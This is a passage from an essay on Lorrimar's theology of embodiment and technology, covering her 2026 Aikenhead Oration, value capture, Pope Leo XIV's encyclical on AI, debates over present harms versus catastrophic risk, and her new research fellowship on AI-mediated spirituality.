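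In 2019 Lorrimar cited AI's poor understanding of stories as a sign that following a narrative depends on having a body. Chatbots now summarise novels and discuss their characters' motives, so that evidence no longer supports her case. Her broader claim could still be right if the models do this by drawing on stories that embodied people wrote.

### Robots have bodies too

Lorrimar finds it ironic that some transhumanists want to escape the body while many AI researchers are paying more attention to it. She cites experiments by Matej Hoffmann and Rolf Pfeifer in which robots processed information better when they could move and sense their surroundings. A robot with a heat sensor can connect the word "hot" with heat it detects, as well as with other words.

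Putting a language model into a robot does not guarantee that it understands the physical world. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that nearly all the models tested did significantly worse on visual tasks than on tasks involving other senses, particularly when they had to reason about space. According to the paper, this could hold back robots that rely on such models to make decisions.

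Better engineering may fix that, but Lorrimar's argument does not depend on engineers failing. A robot's experience would be shaped by its own kind of body. If its motors failed in the heat, it might come to associate coolness with safety and greet its friends with "a cool welcome". Its mind would have a bodily basis, but people would still have to learn how it thought.

Differences between human bodies complicate the comparison. In a note, Lorrimar acknowledges that humans do not share one common body and warns against treating particular types of body as the norm. Some people are born unable to feel temperature. They learn what "a warm welcome" means largely from others, much as a language model does, and their minds are fully human. So if a human mind needs a human body, the reason cannot be that every human body supplies the same experiences.

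## How Christians should judge and use AI

A Catholic hospital deciding whether to buy a particular AI system needs more guidance than the principle that people have worth whatever their abilities. Lorrimar came closest to addressing that kind of question in the Venerable Mary Aikenhead Oration, an annual lecture honouring the Irish founder of the Sisters of Charity. She gave it on 23 July 2026 at Australian Catholic University in North Sydney. The Diocese of Broken Bay's *Optimistic or Overwhelmed* (2026) advertised both seats in the room and a livestream. The organiser, Mary Aikenhead Ministries, confirms the date and provides a summary, a recording and a transcript on its page *Venerable Mary Aikenhead Oration* (2026).

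The full title was "Optimistic or Overwhelmed? Engaging Tech in an Age of Optimisation". The abstract describes people swinging between "awe and anxiety", a pair that also appears in the title of her 2023 article on AI. She now had a new text to work with, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Pope Leo XIV had released two months earlier, on 25 May 2026. *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, 2026) describes an encyclical as one of the Catholic Church's most authoritative kinds of teaching document.

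### People as projects

Lorrimar began with three slang terms that she took as signs of a culture preoccupied with self-improvement and engagement figures: "biohacking" (experimenting on one's own body to improve it), "aura farming" (cultivating an air of effortless cool) and "rage baiting" (provoking anger online to attract attention). According to Catholic Religious Australia, she went on to discuss radical longevity projects, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), "looksmaxxing" communities devoted to physical appearance, and visions of superintelligent AI. In her view, such movements tend to treat people as problems to solve or systems to upgrade.

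Michael Cook's report of the evening quotes Lorrimar as saying that when efficiency becomes the ultimate measure of value, people come to see themselves as "a project to be optimised". Cook mentions that she was drawing on the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* but prints the sentence as hers. It is almost word for word from paragraph 112 (Leo XIV, 2026), so anyone who quotes it should credit Leo. Leo is describing what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions.

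Much optimising is harmless. A woman with diabetes who tracks her blood sugar is trying to improve a number without mistaking it for her worth. Leo's sentence is compatible with this, since it concerns efficiency as the *ultimate* measure, and a few paragraphs later he says it is right to relieve suffering. Lorrimar's earlier work with Burdett also supports this view, as it treats enhancement as neither forbidden nor required. Her complaint makes most sense as one about what people rank highest.

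### How a step count replaced health

Lorrimar used the American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture to explain how people slide into this way of thinking. Value capture happens when someone adopts a simple measure to help them pursue a richer value, and the measure then replaces that value.

Lorrimar gave the example of her own smartwatch. She started watching her daily step count to become healthier, but meeting the target became an obsession. When a malfunction erased a day's data, she realised that she was ready to give up sleep and wellbeing to keep her streak going.

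The malfunction makes this a good example. On an ordinary day, a longer walk improved both her health and her step count, so she couldn't tell which she cared about. The erased steps had already done her whatever good they could, but she was prepared to harm her health to restore the record of them.

A watch that scored sleep as well as steps might not have helped, because she could have become fixated on the combined score. Value capture also doesn't happen to everyone who uses a measure. Some people walk more because of a step count without losing any sleep. Lorrimar's story shows that value capture can happen to a thoughtful person with a good aim, but not how often it happens.

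An institution can do the same thing to people who never chose the measure and, unlike Lorrimar, who could take off her watch, cannot opt out of it. Suppose an aged-care provider buys an AI system that schedules its carers and reports how many residents each one visits per shift. Managers first use the figure to catch missed visits. After a year they treat the home with the most visits as the best home, and a carer who spends twenty minutes with a frightened resident lowers the home's average.

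That difference may be why Lorrimar's remedies are partly political. In *Pope Leo warns tech elite about the moral risks of AI* (Eureka Street, 2026), an article on the encyclical, she calls for "coordinated resistance" to the "value-capture logic" of algorithmic evaluation through governance, regulation and finance.

### Choices inside the tool

The carer's twenty minutes of company would count against her even if the provider's managers were kind and the scheduling system worked perfectly, because whoever designed the system chose to record visits and ignore company. Lorrimar made this point by quoting Leo's statement that every technical tool "embodies choices and priorities" through what it measures, ignores and optimises.

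The quotation matches paragraph 104 of the encyclical, where Leo XIV concludes from it that people should ask whether they are using a system for good or bad purposes, and also examine its design and the view of the human person in its data and models. A user's good intentions will not correct a system that treats some lives as less worthy or excludes people with no chance of appeal.

In an earlier essay for The Melbourne Anglican, Lorrimar asked Christians to weigh the motives behind a technology and its outcomes. In the oration she asked them to consider how it is built as well. According to Mary Aikenhead Ministries, she urged leaders of Catholic ministries to consider how AI is developed and governed as well as how it is used, and to let "ethical, values-based KPIs" guide what they adopt.

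That advice is hard to reconcile with her smartwatch example. Key performance indicators (KPIs) are the kind of measure that can capture a value. If the aged-care provider set a target for "meaningful conversations", carers would soon be logging conversations to meet it. The phrase comes from the organiser's summary and may not be Lorrimar's own.

In the same summary, she also challenged leaders to look past efficiency and productivity and consider whether a technology helps people form more authentic relationships and live in deeper communion with one another and with the earth. This question avoids the problem because it is hard to turn into a score, but that also makes it of little help to a purchasing committee choosing between two similar products.

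### The people and companies behind AI

Lorrimar also asked her audience about the hidden workers who help train AI systems. Leo XIV describes millions of people who label data, train models and moderate content, which can mean looking at disturbing material. Many are young people, mostly women, and they work in demanding conditions for very low pay. Further back in the supply chain, children in some regions do dangerous work crushing the material that contains rare earth elements for devices and chips.

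Her concern about corporate power also clearly comes from Leo, who argues that a few large companies control much of the world's data, computing power and digital platforms, and that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money and expertise. He applies this even to efforts to give AI good values, writing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality will be.

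Lorrimar writes in Eureka Street that the encyclical "is not good news for the technological elite", and that the only way forward for AI involves rescuing it from monopolistic control and sharing its benefits with everyone. She lists Leo's proposals, including taxes to redistribute wealth from technology and slower development while people work out broadly representative moral frameworks. She also warns that the presence of Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the encyclical's launch was not an endorsement of the industry, and notes that Olah acknowledged that the industry's incentives do not always favour the common good.

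Mary Aikenhead Ministries reports that Lorrimar asked Catholic organisations to use their collective influence so that the technologies they rely on do not depend on exploitative supply chains or unjust labour practices. A single school buying an AI product probably won't get a real answer if it asks who labels the company's data and for what wage, but a national network of hospitals, schools and universities could make the answer a condition of purchase.

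### Do fears of extinction distract from present harms?

According to Catholic Religious Australia, Lorrimar warned against utopian and catastrophic stories about AI because either can distract from what the technology is already doing to people. She cited Luke Munn, a scholar at the University of Queensland, for the point that people who dream of a technological paradise or predict a machine-driven apocalypse risk placing too much faith in technology. Nothing in Cook's report suggests that Lorrimar denied AI could cause a catastrophe.

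The worry that discussing extinction draws attention away from underpaid workers is plausible when time is short. If a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing on AI discussing extinction, it will not hear from a content moderator. But Cook's report includes no evidence that people who fear extinction care less about these workers, and some measures would address both concerns. For example, independent inspection of AI companies could uncover both bad working conditions and dangerous models.

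Munn's point, as Lorrimar relayed it, works better against hope than against fear. Someone who expects AI to end all disease is trusting it, but a villager who expects a dam to burst is hardly putting faith in it. The optimist and the pessimist do both believe that AI will be very powerful. That belief is harder to dismiss as hype now that AI systems solve major open problems in mathematics.

The encyclical itself gives reasons to take severe risks seriously. Leo XIV writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that much of what happens inside those systems remains unknown. He describes a commercial and geopolitical race to make them more powerful. He warns that AI in war can make it easier to resort to force and shield people from responsibility. On his account, companies and governments are hurrying to deploy systems that nobody fully understands, sometimes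 in decisions about killing. A system that behaved in ways its developers never intended could do enormous damage there.

These passages make it reasonable to worry about severe harm from AI, and that worry comes from distrust of the technology and its makers. Leo does not argue in them that AI will wipe out humanity, and he gives no way to estimate the odds.

Present harms still have a strong claim to attention, because the victims are already suffering and some of the remedies, such as fair pay, are well known. But a severe risk can deserve effort even if it is unlikely. A hospital repairs a broken lift this week and also keeps its fire exits clear, although it may never have a fire. The image of God gives no reason to neglect present harms or future risks, since the people a future catastrophe would harm have the same worth as a data labeller today.

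### What Lorrimar recommends

Lorrimar rejected both pessimism about technology and outright refusal of AI. She called for "vigilance", a word she borrowed from Leo, and for efforts to develop technologies that help people flourish. Cook reports four recommendations she made, without saying that she took them from the encyclical. Each has a parallel there, but each can also be justified without theology.

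| Recommendation | Parallel in the encyclical | A secular reason |
|---|---|---|
| More transparent models | Opaque systems make it harder to correct errors | People cannot contest a decision they cannot understand |
| Greater public accountability | Someone must answer for decisions and remedy harm | Those who hold power should answer for how they use it |
| Data practices based on consent | Individuals should be able to decide how others use their data | People have a right to privacy |
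| AI that complements human creativity | Heavy reliance on AI can weaken creativity and judgement | Many people value creative work or earn a living from it |

Leo XIV observes that data is the product of many contributors and suggests managing it as a shared good, which goes further than requiring consent. For example, a man who gives a company his DNA also reveals a good deal about his sister, who has not consented. Asking his permission is necessary, but it does not protect her.

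The recommendation about creativity is the closest to Lorrimar's own theology, in which God made humans to create. It is also the hardest to apply, because the same system can complement one person and replace another. A composer who uses AI to try out orchestrations may write more adventurous music but stop hiring her arranger. In her reported remarks, Lorrimar does not say whose creativity should come first.

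She sounded more hopeful in the oration than in Eureka Street, where she observed that Leo finds many more reasons to be vigilant about current AI than to value it. She told her Sydney audience that "we can be excited and hopeful" about technologies developed and used in a different paradigm, but only if people regard others as created for relationship and communion.

### How much depends on the image of God?

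Much of this would be familiar to people who don't read the Bible. The legal scholar Anna Su writes in *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*, published in The Immanent Frame, that the sections on AI in Pope Leo's encyclical will sound familiar to anyone immersed in debates about AI ethics, whatever their politics. A post on the University of Vienna's science and technology studies blog likens Leo's claim that technology is never neutral to an established idea in that field, that social practices and technologies shape each other.

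Secular institutions have taken up Catholic social teaching before. Shafiabady and colleagues recall that in 1907 the Australian judge H. B. Higgins drew on Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour when he set out principles for a fair living wage. Employers owed this wage whether or not they accepted the pope's theology.

The image of God gives a reason why everyone counts. Leo XIV teaches that dignity is God's gift to every person, so the woman labelling images for a few dollars a day matters as much as the engineer who uses her labels. A secular reader can agree on the basis of human rights, but will need another account of where equal worth comes from.

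Christians need further premises, mostly factual, to derive a policy from equal worth. Two Christians who agree completely about the image of God could disagree about whether a company should publish its model for anyone to download. One might favour publication because outsiders could then inspect the model, while the other might oppose it because criminals could use it. The doctrine requires them both to care about the possible victims, but they also need evidence about what criminals would do with the model.

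Su thinks the encyclical could have said more about what it means to be human. She points to Thomas Aquinas's view that people acquire virtues by repeated action and lose them through disuse. If AI makes someone's decisions or shapes how they grieve, they get fewer chances to practise patience or love. A man who has a chatbot write all his letters of condolence may send better letters but become worse at consoling his friends. This objection fits well with James K. A. Smith's account of worship, which Lorrimar used in 2019. It does not strictly require belief in God, since Aquinas took much of his account of virtue from Aristotle.

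Religious and secular judgements are more likely to differ when people use AI for religious purposes. If a chatbot's spiritual advice leaves a user calmer and less lonely, a secular assessor may see no problem, but a Christian may also want to know whether the advice was true and whether it led the user towards God.

### Studying spiritual guidance from AI

On 9 September 2026, the University of Notre Dame Australia announced in *Notre Dame awarded ARC Future Fellowship to explore how AI impacts spirituality* (2026) that the Australian Research Council had awarded Lorrimar a Future Fellowship worth $1,148,446 over four years. The fellowship will fund her research on what such users are doing, in a project called "AI-Mediated Spirituality in Australia: Protecting Wellbeing, Reducing Risk". It has no published findings yet.

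The project will use surveys, interviews and observation of people in their daily lives to find out who uses AI for spiritual purposes, how they use it and what happens to them. The possible benefits under study include a stronger sense of purpose and belonging. Lorrimar names misinformation, echo chambers and harmful beliefs among the risks, and the announcement also lists vulnerability to extreme beliefs. She says that medical and therapeutic uses of AI already receive significant attention, but nobody yet understands the spiritual ones. The intended audience includes educators, health professionals, policymakers and spiritual communities.

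Cause and effect will be difficult to separate. If a survey finds that people who pray with a chatbot are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Interviews and observation over several months could help show which came first. They could also test Leo XIV's fear that people who receive simulated care may gradually lose the desire for real human relationships.

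The project's title puts wellbeing first, and researchers usually measure wellbeing with a questionnaire. Suppose a retired teacher starts asking a chatbot about God each night, reports a greater sense of belonging, and stops going to her parish. Her score has improved, but her spiritual life may not have, and Lorrimar's own account of value capture is a reason not to judge it by the score.
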